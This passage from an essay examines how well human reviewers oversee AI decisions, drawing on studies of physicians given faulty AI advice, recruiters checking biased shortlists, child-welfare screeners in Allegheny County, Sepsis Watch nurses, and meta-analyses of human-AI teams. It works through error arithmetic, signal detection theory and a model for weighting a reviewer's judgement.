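Her review raises the number of errors from 20 to 57, counting the 8 she missed and the 49 she introduced. To break even, she would have to keep her false alarms to 12 out of 980, or about 1.2%. Her employer may not notice the problem, because 61 overrides look like diligent work even though only about one in five was right.

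Her work is still worth having if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a needless change (49 divided by 12). That could easily be true of a missed tumour and an unnecessary second scan. If the system were worse, with 200 of the 1,000 answers wrong, she would fix 120 and spoil 40, cutting the errors from 200 to 120. With these hit and false-alarm rates, she reduces errors when the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time and adds to them when it is wrong less often.

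Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones from her general readiness to reject. Imagine that every answer strikes her as more or less suspicious, and that the correct answers and the wrong ones form two overlapping bell curves along that scale. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks. The *criterion*, *c*, is the point at which she starts to reject, measured from halfway between the peaks:

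- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0. For this reviewer, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a *d′* of about 1.90 and a *c* of about 0.70. A positive *c* means that she needs rather strong evidence before she rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study whose overseers were language models, interprets a more negative *c* as a stronger predisposition to reject.

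Telling her to be more cautious about rejecting answers would hardly help. With a *d′* of 1.90, she does best by rejecting only the answers that look most clearly wrong. She would then catch about 3 of the 20 errors and spoil about 1 correct answer, which leaves 18 or 19 errors. To keep catching 60% of the errors and spoil no more answers than she fixes, she would need a *d′* of about 2.5. So she has to get better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or she needs better evidence.

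*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy alone can conceal this. Suppose two reviewers practise on 100 answers, half of them wrong. One catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 40% of the correct answers, while the other catches 60% and wrongly changes 20%. Both end up with 70 correct answers, and both have a *d′* of about 1.1. But on the 1,000 answers with 20 errors, the first reviewer would end up with 396 wrong answers and the second with 204, nearly all of them answers that were correct before the reviewer changed them.

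Most experiments resemble the practice set because researchers need many errors to measure whether people catch them. The hit rates from these experiments are informative, but a workplace with a good system will have far more correct outputs that reviewers could mistakenly change.

### Physicians with a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

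Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording themselves first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*, because it forces people to think about a case before they can rely on a suggestion.

In the first block, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly, while the AI they were checking got nine out of ten right. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one error. The limit in the example above was 1.2%.

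By the last block, participants' accuracy had fallen to 58%. The AI was wrong in every case in that block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors. From the second block onwards, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The second group's unaided classifications did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so these participants must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

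Few of them realised that the system was failing. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. The researchers had intended an extra clue in the last block, where even the picture of the sound didn't match the recording. Participants lost some trust in the AI, but the group that answered first lost confidence in their own unaided answers sooner, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

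The study has limits. The participants worked in a quiet room with headphones and knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording was made. A doctor seeing the patient in person could also have examined him. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last block two things went wrong at once. Real malfunctions may be less drastic, which would probably make them harder to notice.

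Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for success. Under the first, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first standard while the AI was good and the second once it was bad. A hospital that never specifies which standard it is using could always find a block of results that counts as a success.

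They also propose that hospitals and developers use tools that track outputs over many patients to detect malfunctions. This seems right, because a physician who sees ten patients is unlikely to notice that an error rate has risen from 10% to 40%, while an analyst with a thousand results would almost certainly notice.

### Bad advice from a chatbot

Written advice may be harder to reject than a bare label such as "abnormal", because it comes with reasons. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined such advice in ordinary work at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of the staff there are clinical officers, non-physicians who may diagnose and prescribe independently. After writing up a visit, they could press a button to send their notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It returned comments,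 which they were free to ignore.

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024 and judged that the chatbot had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, most often an inappropriate medicine. The clinicians ignored the harmful advice in 48 cases, adopted it partly in 42 and adopted it fully in 25. Their hit rate was 42% if only complete rejection counts as a hit. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been harmed.

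The same clinicians made little use of the good advice. The panel considered 86% of the chatbot's responses helpful, yet clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. The advice removed or reduced a risk in the original notes in 118 visits, only around a fifth of the visits where the notes contained a risk. These clinicians often ignored the chatbot, so they were not simply gullible, but they did not reliably ignore it when it was wrong.

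The two rates are hard to compare fairly, because harmless advice may sometimes have left nothing to change. The panel also had to infer from the records whether a clinician had followed the advice or reached the same conclusion alone.

A randomised trial avoids that last problem. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran one in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

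Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The group given faulty advice still received sound advice in three of the six cases. If the faulty advice lowered scores only in the other three, it lowered them by about 28 points.

The trial shows that bad chatbot advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice does, even when physicians can choose not to read it. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also doesn't measure how often they caught errors, because physicians also earned points for good supporting evidence and sensible next steps.

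### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Unfairness, such as the accent problem at the call centre, can be harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a "fair" or an "unfair" AI system. The lab trained the fair system on data without protected characteristics such as gender and nationality (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

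The professionals were just as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, though some remained. If people reject fair and unfair advice equally often, their sensitivity to unfairness is zero, however experienced they are. That may be too harsh a reading here, because a fair and an unfair system will agree about many applicants, and following either is harmless in those cases. But the professionals clearly did not provide the safeguard an employer would want.

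Data from the Danish job portal Jobindex look more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each route to a shortlist, they calculated the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and anything lower means women were under-represented.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
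|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, with no human selection | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched themselves | 0.854 |

When recruiters picked candidates from the AI's list, the ratio for those they contacted was 0.791. This corrected part of the list's imbalance, but the ratio was still slightly lower than for recruiters who never opened the list. The improvement came from their own searches afterwards, where the ratio was 0.876. Kaya and Bogers think looking at the list first somehow improved those searches.

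A simpler explanation is that the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, partly based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The comparison with the AI alone is more convincing, because the AI produced a list for every vacancy and the gap is larger.

The ratio also has a limited meaning. It compares the people selected with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so it says nothing about whether recruiters chose the best candidates. Different occupations for men and women could account for some of the gap, although women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories when the analysis took each category separately. (Kaya works at Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.)

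The Danish recruiters corrected some of the bias, while the Italian and German professionals did not. The studies measured different things, so any explanation of the difference is partly a guess. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, and they do most of the searching themselves. The ratio also rose with the attention they gave a candidate, from those they only saw in a list to those they contacted. A person who only confirms or rejects a recommendation has less opportunity to search or to consider candidates closely.

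Better recommendations can make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. He called this effect falling asleep at the wheel.

### The average of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis largely concerns humans in the loop.

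To compare results across tasks as different as making diagnoses and estimating house prices, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results on creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Most workplace reviews are choices between fixed options, since the reviewer can only approve or reject.

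Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, adding the AI's advice produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates this neatly, because the researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

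| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In signal detection terms, the bird experts had a high enough *d′* to improve on the AI, but the people reading hotel reviews did not.

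The check did most harm where staff check an algorithm that predicts better than they do, which is the situation Green complained about and one that many workplaces are in. People with AI still beat people alone by 0.74 in that situation, but the benefit comes from the AI, so an employer can't cite it as evidence that the human check works.

The average has two weaknesses as a guide to oversight. First, an organisation seldom knows in advance whether its staff or its AI will be better at a new task, so it can identify "the better of the two" only in hindsight. Second, the experiments measured average performance, but a reviewer's job may be to prevent a few disasters. A reviewer who spoils 49 routine answers and prevents one fatal overdose would score badly in this analysis.

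The 2024 analysis mostly covered older AI that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats it for generative AI, using AI agents that find new papers, extract their results and update the estimates. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

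The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone. Removing outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies agree, which is fairly strong evidence that more capable AI has not solved the problem. More capable AI could make it worse, since the AI will be better than its reviewer at more and more tasks.

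### Do the proposed remedies work?

Green recommended that reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, as did Sterz and colleagues. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, offers some support for this. In it, the researcher Xu reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

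But less deference does not necessarily mean better decisions. In the heart-sound study, the group that answered first did no better overall, and it did worse in the last block, with 52% correct against the other group's 65%. I would not read much into that result, because it appeared only in the block where sound and picture didn't match.

But the study gives no reason to expect that answering first will protect people from bad advice, because participants who had committed to a correct answer still abandoned it. The Kenyan clinicians had also written their notes before asking for comments, and they at least partly adopted more than half of the harmful advice.

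A reviewer's own answer, given before she sees the AI's advice, may be more useful to the organisation than to her. Suppose a physician is right three times in four, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate in about 30% of cases, and with one that is always wrong in 75%. If the hospital records her answers, an analyst can spot the rise in disagreements even if she doesn't. This takes more time, because she has to work through every case herself.

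The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more over working alone when the AI provided explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Explanations can also persuade people of something false. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

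In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, the faulty advice lowered the physicians' scores even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that included the critical evaluation of its output. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Professional experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, but it did in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 20% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 46%. When it was right, both groups rated around 80% correctly.

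There is better evidence for warnings about the specific case under review. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from GPT-5.1. As in the first trial, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. This time, one group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

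The result is promising, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light also depends on other AI systems, and if all three make the same mistake as the chatbot, it will be green when it should be red.

A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, so it can make a reviewer more suspicious but can't help her tell wrong answers from correct ones. Suppose such a warning leads the reviewer with a *d′* of 1.90 to catch 80% of errors instead of 60%. Her false-alarm rate would rise to about 14.5%. Of the 1,000 answers, she would fix 16 wrong ones and spoil about 142 correct ones, so the warning would more than double the number of errors she leaves behind.

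A more radical remedy is to give the person and the AI separate parts of the decision, so that the person no longer redoes all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few for a firm result. The 2026 update found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the AI. These studies were not designed to test that difference, so the benefit remains a hypothesis, but it fits the arithmetic. The HR manager at the call centre could let the software calculate the score and check only whether the employee had changed jobs during the three months. She would have fewer chances to change a correct score to a wrong one, and would spend her time on something the software cannot check.

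## What people at work know that the AI system does not

The call centre's HR manager can check for a recent transfer only if she knows that transfers happen and that complaints calls take longer. The software lacks both facts unless somebody put them in its data. An employer that wants reviewers to contribute knowledge the AI system lacks therefore has to find out what that knowledge is and who in the organisation has it.

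### Three kinds of context

Case context is knowledge of the particular person or case. Domain context is knowledge of the field, including a sense of what a plausible error looks like. Workforce context is knowledge of how the work is really done, as well as of skills, agreements and the effects of AI on staff.

When a fact is hard to classify, it helps to imagine changing first the person, then the workplace. Case context stops applying if a different person takes the job. Workforce context still applies to the new person, but not at another workplace. Domain context applies after either change because it holds across the field.

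Take an invented example. A warehouse uses software that flags packers as unproductive if they stay below 85% of a target of 60 items an hour. One packer handles 1,440 items in a 40-hour week. That is 36 an hour, or 60% of the target, so the software flags her. It has no data on three facts:

- **Case context:** she is recovering from a shoulder injury, and her employer agreed to lighter duties with a target of 50 items an hour.
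- **Domain context:** a quarter of her items were glassware, which takes twice as long to pack properly. The software counts a wine glass and a towel as one item each.
- **Workforce context:** her shift was short of staff, and she spent 10 of her 40 hours training two new colleagues because nobody else could.

Excluding her training hours, she packed 48 items an hour. Counting each of the 360 glass items as two raises that to 60, which is 120% of her agreed target of 50.

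A reviewer who knew only about the lighter duties would put the packer at 72% of the target. The figure would be 75% for a reviewer who knew only about the glassware and 80% for one who knew only about the training. All three would still confirm the flag, but a reviewer who knew any two of the facts would clear her. The result depends on the numbers, and in a real warehouse one fact may be enough. But a different person usually knows each fact, so a reviewer can be well informed about one and still get the case wrong.

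| Knowledge | Who usually holds it | Could the employer record it? | What goes unseen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case context | The person concerned, her supervisor, HR | Usually, though she may want to keep it private | The output suits most people but not this one |
| Domain context | Specialists and experienced practitioners | Standards yes, a feel for what looks wrong only partly | The system uses a poor measure for a whole type of work |
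| Workforce context | Colleagues, shift leaders, staff representatives | Rotas and agreements yes, informal help rarely | The output blames a person for how the employer organised the work |
| Technical knowledge | Developers, data analysts, IT staff | Mostly, in test results and documentation | The system fails in a known way and nobody recognises it |

The last row differs from the others because it is knowledge about the tool, and it goes out of date when the employer replaces the tool. In the warehouse, it might be the fact that handheld scanners lose items where the wireless signal is weak. A radiologist interviewed in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) wished that software that looks for bleeding in the brain would warn him when the scan's slice thickness or angle made its answer less reliable.

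Some errors take both technical knowledge and domain context to find. An analyst can see from the warehouse software's formula that it counts every item alike, but may not realize that the count is misleading without knowing that glassware takes longer.

### Why some of this knowledge stays out of the data

Much of this knowledge is missing from the system by accident. The lighter-duties agreement is already in an HR file that the software doesn't read, and the warehouse could log training hours if it added a code for them. In such cases the employer should fix the data, because paying a reviewer to look up the same missing fact every week costs more than linking the database.

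Other facts are easy to state but hard to collect. Economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could tell anyone which ship has space, but that fact is useful for only a short time, and there are countless similar facts. Similarly, a shift leader could record every time one packer helped another, but this would take up much of her day, and few of the entries would ever matter.

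In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we can know more than we can tell. We recognise a familiar face among thousands, for example, but cannot say how. An experienced packer may likewise feel that a box is badly packed as soon as she lifts it.

This is a good argument against trying to write down an expert's rules, but a weaker one against modern AI. Software now recognises faces very well because it learns from examples, so nobody has to explain how recognition works. Such software cannot learn tacit knowledge only where examples are missing, for instance when no sensor records how the box felt.

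For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman watched people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system compared their actions with a plan of the copying job, but it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button, and none of the talking, guessing and trying things out in between. Suchman argued that people use a plan as a resource while they respond to whatever comes up, so the plan doesn't determine what they do. A rota is a plan in this sense. It lists who should have been packing on Tuesday, but the shift leader knows what people did after two of them called in sick.

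Hayek's and Suchman's arguments hold up better than Polanyi's because both concern what information reaches the system. Cheaper sensors and AI that can read messages or listen to calls will make more of that information available. But an employer would have to monitor its staff much more closely to collect it, and employees who know they are being monitored may say less.

### Allegheny County: a tool with the wrong numbers

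Researchers have studied these differences in knowledge unusually closely at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green mentioned the hotline's tool in his criticism of oversight. Call screeners there take reports of possible neglect, look up the family's records and recommend whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child, its first version predicted separately whether the county would remove the child from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again in that time. Screening staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if a child's removal score was 18 or more. According to Allegheny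 County DHS (2024), the department responsible, the tool should help staff miss fewer children at risk, spare families needless investigations and use data more consistently. The department also says that screeners always keep their discretion.

At first, some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it missed parts of a family's history and displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw up to December 2017 with the scores they should have seen.

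Staff often investigated cases that the tool had scored too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. The outcomes support their judgement. Of the cases they investigated in this range, the county later provided services in more than half of those with too low a score and in 15% of the others. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

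The same three researchers qualified these results in a second paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). The fault did not affect cases at random, so the cases with low scores may have been unusually serious. Only 41 cases had a wrong flag, and staff seemed more willing to investigate these than similar cases without one, which hints at automation bias. The researchers still found strong evidence that staff did not simply follow scores that were too low.

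Screeners could have reached a sound decision without noticing the fault, because they had the call itself and the family's original records, which were still correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The missing facts were already in the county's database, and a programmer could have restored them by repairing the queries. So the study mainly supports giving reviewers the original records and teaching them how to read those records, and it provides less evidence about knowledge that never gets into a database.

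### What the screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) filled that gap in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* by spending about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same office.

Much of what these workers used was context about the case. In one case, the score was high apparently because the tool had included the father's record, but the screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a visiting relative, and the tool had no data on the visit. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a family with the maximum score of 20 whose child was already in state custody. The caseworker saw no use in investigating the home.

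The screeners also recognised what they called retaliation reports, in which parents in a custody dispute repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score, so a quarrel between adults may look like growing danger to a child. The screeners considered truancy a poor sign of danger in a 15-year-old, even if the score was high.

Knowing how the staff are coping can push a reviewer towards a decision that suits the staff better than the person affected. One supervisor decided against investigating a case with a score of 13 to spare the caseworkers, who had complained about investigations the supervisor had ordered under pressure. The supervisor understood the workload, and an agency with too few caseworkers has to set priorities somehow, but the workload has no bearing on whether that child was safe.

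Cheng and colleagues linked the screeners' knowledge to a measurable result. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with long public records and underestimated it for families without them. For instance, a family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer traces in county data than one that uses public services. Black families in the county tend to have longer records, so correcting these errors would also reduce the difference between Black and white children.

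Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated the figures in an *Extended Analysis* after the county supplied better data:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone, investigating every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Part of the difference could arise because staff investigated fewer families overall, so Fogliato and colleagues compared the tool and the staff at the same number of investigations. The tool alone then produced a gap of 15 points between cases with and without Black children, while staff using the tool produced a gap of 9. The gap was also 9 points before the tool was introduced, so staff kept the tool from widening the gap but did not reduce it.

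An algorithm can also influence workers' decisions. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to one reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. But a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. The tool looked more accurate than the staff on the original data but slightly less accurate on the corrected data, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

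### What the screeners were missing

The county published detailed documents about the tool for outsiders but deliberately told its own staff little about how the tool calculated a score. Designers and managers worried that screeners would adjust their entries to get the result they wanted. This worry had some basis, since one participant admitted to holding back when entering allegations that might push the score up unfairly.

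So the screeners investigated the tool themselves. They guessed scores before running it and discussed the results that surprised them. Sometimes they left out a family member and ran it again to see what changed. They got a good deal right, including that earlier reports raise the score. But they believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, when more children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the entries.

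Without technical knowledge, they could not fully use their other knowledge. The screener who knew about the jailed father had to guess that his record was behind the high score. If she was right, it made sense to ignore the score, but if it came from something she had overlooked, she should have heeded it. A list of the main factors behind the score would have helped her tell which was true, although it would also have made the entries easier to manipulate.

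The tool also covered a different period from the one the screeners were concerned with: it predicted events over two years, and they wanted to know whether a child was safe now. The county intended the longer view as a useful addition, but nobody had explained to the screeners how to combine the two. Some rejected the idea of considering long-term risk, and others were willing to consider it but didn't know how much weight to give it.

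Several workers felt they should not disagree with the tool too often, because an analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings. Some said they occasionally followed a score against their own judgement. When they sent in objections, they tended to get explanations of why the score was right. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the screeners had a good deal of epistemic access, but the organisation weakened their causal power.

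The researchers studied only 13 people in one office, and these people did not always describe their own behavior accurately. One screener said they had never changed a recommendation because of the score, then did so in front of the researchers after seeing a high score.

### Sepsis Watch: getting a correct warning to the right person

Context helped staff in Allegheny County decide when to depart from a score, and nurses at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina needed it to get doctors to consider a score at all. The Duke score comes from Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data, to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early.

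The system launched on 5 November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped develop it. From then on, rapid response nurses based in the cardiac intensive care unit reviewed its warnings and passed them on to doctors in the emergency department. This reversed the usual order, because a nurse from another unit was now telling a doctor which patients to worry about, based on a calculation that neither could see.

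Doctors were sometimes indifferent to the system's warnings or suspicious of them. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the system had picked a patient, because the warning came from an algorithm. She and her colleagues developed new routines that made the warnings more acceptable. According to *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with Sarro and a manager from the project, they also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules.

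Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this repair work. In their account, a new system breaks existing social arrangements, such as who informs whom and who may question whom, and people have to repair these before the technology can work as intended. Elish, who described the moral crumple zone, here examines the same kind of employee before anything has gone wrong.

The Duke nurses' knowledge of the workforce context was useful in getting from a warning to a treatment, a step that tests of the algorithm alone leave out. It would not have made the risk estimates more accurate. The Kenyan clinics had a similar problem, as clinicians there changed nothing in most visits even though the chatbot's comments were usually helpful. A hospital that judged the Duke nurses only by the number of false warnings they stopped would miss most of their contribution.

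The evidence is qualitative, and the researchers were close to the project. Elish (2018) based her early account on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, in collaboration with the Duke team. She also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with people who built the system. Working with the team gave her good access to the work, but the interviews can't show how many warnings doctors would have ignored without the nurses.

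### Systems that leave no room for what workers know

Recent studies describe workplaces where people have relevant knowledge but little chance to use it. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers, five of them in banks where software approves or refuses loans. Two branch managers said that, in their experience, customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance were better risks than the software's decisions suggested. The managers had little opportunity to add this information or change the result, but they still had to explain the refusal to the customer.

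At the bank, an employee received domain and case context, but it went no further. Scheduling software can keep workforce context from being shared at all. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that he talked much less with managers and coworkers since the software had taken over the assignments. In those conversations, people had asked questions, negotiated exceptions and learned the job. He suspected the software kept giving one coworker the same station because she was fast, but he couldn't check. A manager who no longer has these conversations will also know less when she reviews what the software does.

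Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* that such failures have a social cause. They claim that in social work, home care and school teaching, developers and managers underestimate what the job involves, leave workers out of the design and then blame them when the tool disappoints. One example is tutoring software that lets each pupil work at their own pace. Teachers had to keep the class roughly together so that pupils could discuss the same material, and some eventually gave the software up. Home care aides worried that software for matching them with patients ignored personality and compassion.

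According to the review, early medical decision tools also failed, but doctors could ignore them, which gave developers a reason to find out what doctors needed. Care workers and social workers can rarely refuse to use a tool, so developers have less reason to find out what they need. This explanation is plausible, but the review can't establish it because it draws on selected cases, many from the team's own research, and doesn't measure whether tools fail more often in low-status jobs than in others.

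Workers' knowledge has limits too. A supply chain analyst in the study by Lee and colleagues complained that some people ignored the software's schedule because it didn't suit them, and disrupted the work of everyone who depended on them. A worker may know why an assignment is wrong for her station but not that a delivery elsewhere depends on it. Workforce context is spread across an organisation, and an employee on the floor and an analyst in the office may each know a part that the other doesn't.

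## When a reviewer's knowledge improves decisions

Employees often know things that an AI system doesn't, but their overrides don't necessarily improve its decisions. A reviewer can still be less accurate than the AI if she misinterprets what she knows or weighs it badly against other information. How much her knowledge helps depends on how the organisation uses it.

### Better informed but less accurate

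Suppose the call centre wants to estimate an employee's true performance, *Y* = *X* + *U*. *X* is the part the call logs show, and *U* is everything relevant that they leave out, such as the effect of a transfer to the complaints line. *X* and *U* are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The software sees only *X*, so its best estimate is *X*. It is wrong by *U* every time, which gives it a mean squared error of 1. The HR manager sees both parts, but her judgements are noisy. She is harsher on some days than on others, and a single angry customer can sway her. If this noise is independent of everything else and has a variance of 2, her mean squared error is 2.

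Replacing the software's estimate with the reviewer's doubles the error, but the company can still use what she knows about *U*, rather than ignore it, by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. With a weight *w* on her estimate and 1 − *w* on the software's, the error is (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*², which is lowest when *w* is one third.

| Estimate the company uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
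| The manager's | 2 |
| The software's | 1 |
| The average of the two | 3/4 |
| Two thirds software, one third manager | 2/3 |

The weight is one third because the gap between the two estimates is *U* plus her noise, and *U* accounts for 1 of the gap's variance of 3. So if the software's estimate for an employee is 40 and hers is 55, the best guess is 45.

If the quantities follow bell curves, this holds for gaps of any size. Letting her override the software only when she strongly disagrees would therefore still raise the error, because a large gap usually contains a lot of noise as well as a lot of information. Letting her override it freely reduces the error only if her noise has a smaller variance than what the software misses.

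The bottom row of the table shows complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The person needn't be better than the AI, but she must contribute something it lacks, and somebody must give her contribution roughly the right weight. That is difficult when the decision is yes or no, because a manager who can only confirm or cancel a dismissal can't move a third of the way toward her own view. Her employer could treat her view as one input to a later decision, or allow overrides only for reasons that have proved reliable.

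An employer cannot tell from accuracy scores who has something to contribute. Suppose a second manager knows nothing beyond the call logs, and her noise has a variance of 1. Her mean squared error is also 2, half from noise and half from missing *U*, but the best weight for her estimate is zero. The two managers would have equally good track records, although only the first is useful as a check on the software.

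### A test for knowledge that nobody recorded

The calculation adapts an illustration by Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, who wanted to tell such experts apart when no record of *U* exists. Their procedure, ExpertTest, needs only past cases with the recorded facts, the expert's judgement and the eventual outcome:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
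2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case receives the judgement she made about its twin.
4. Count the errors again.
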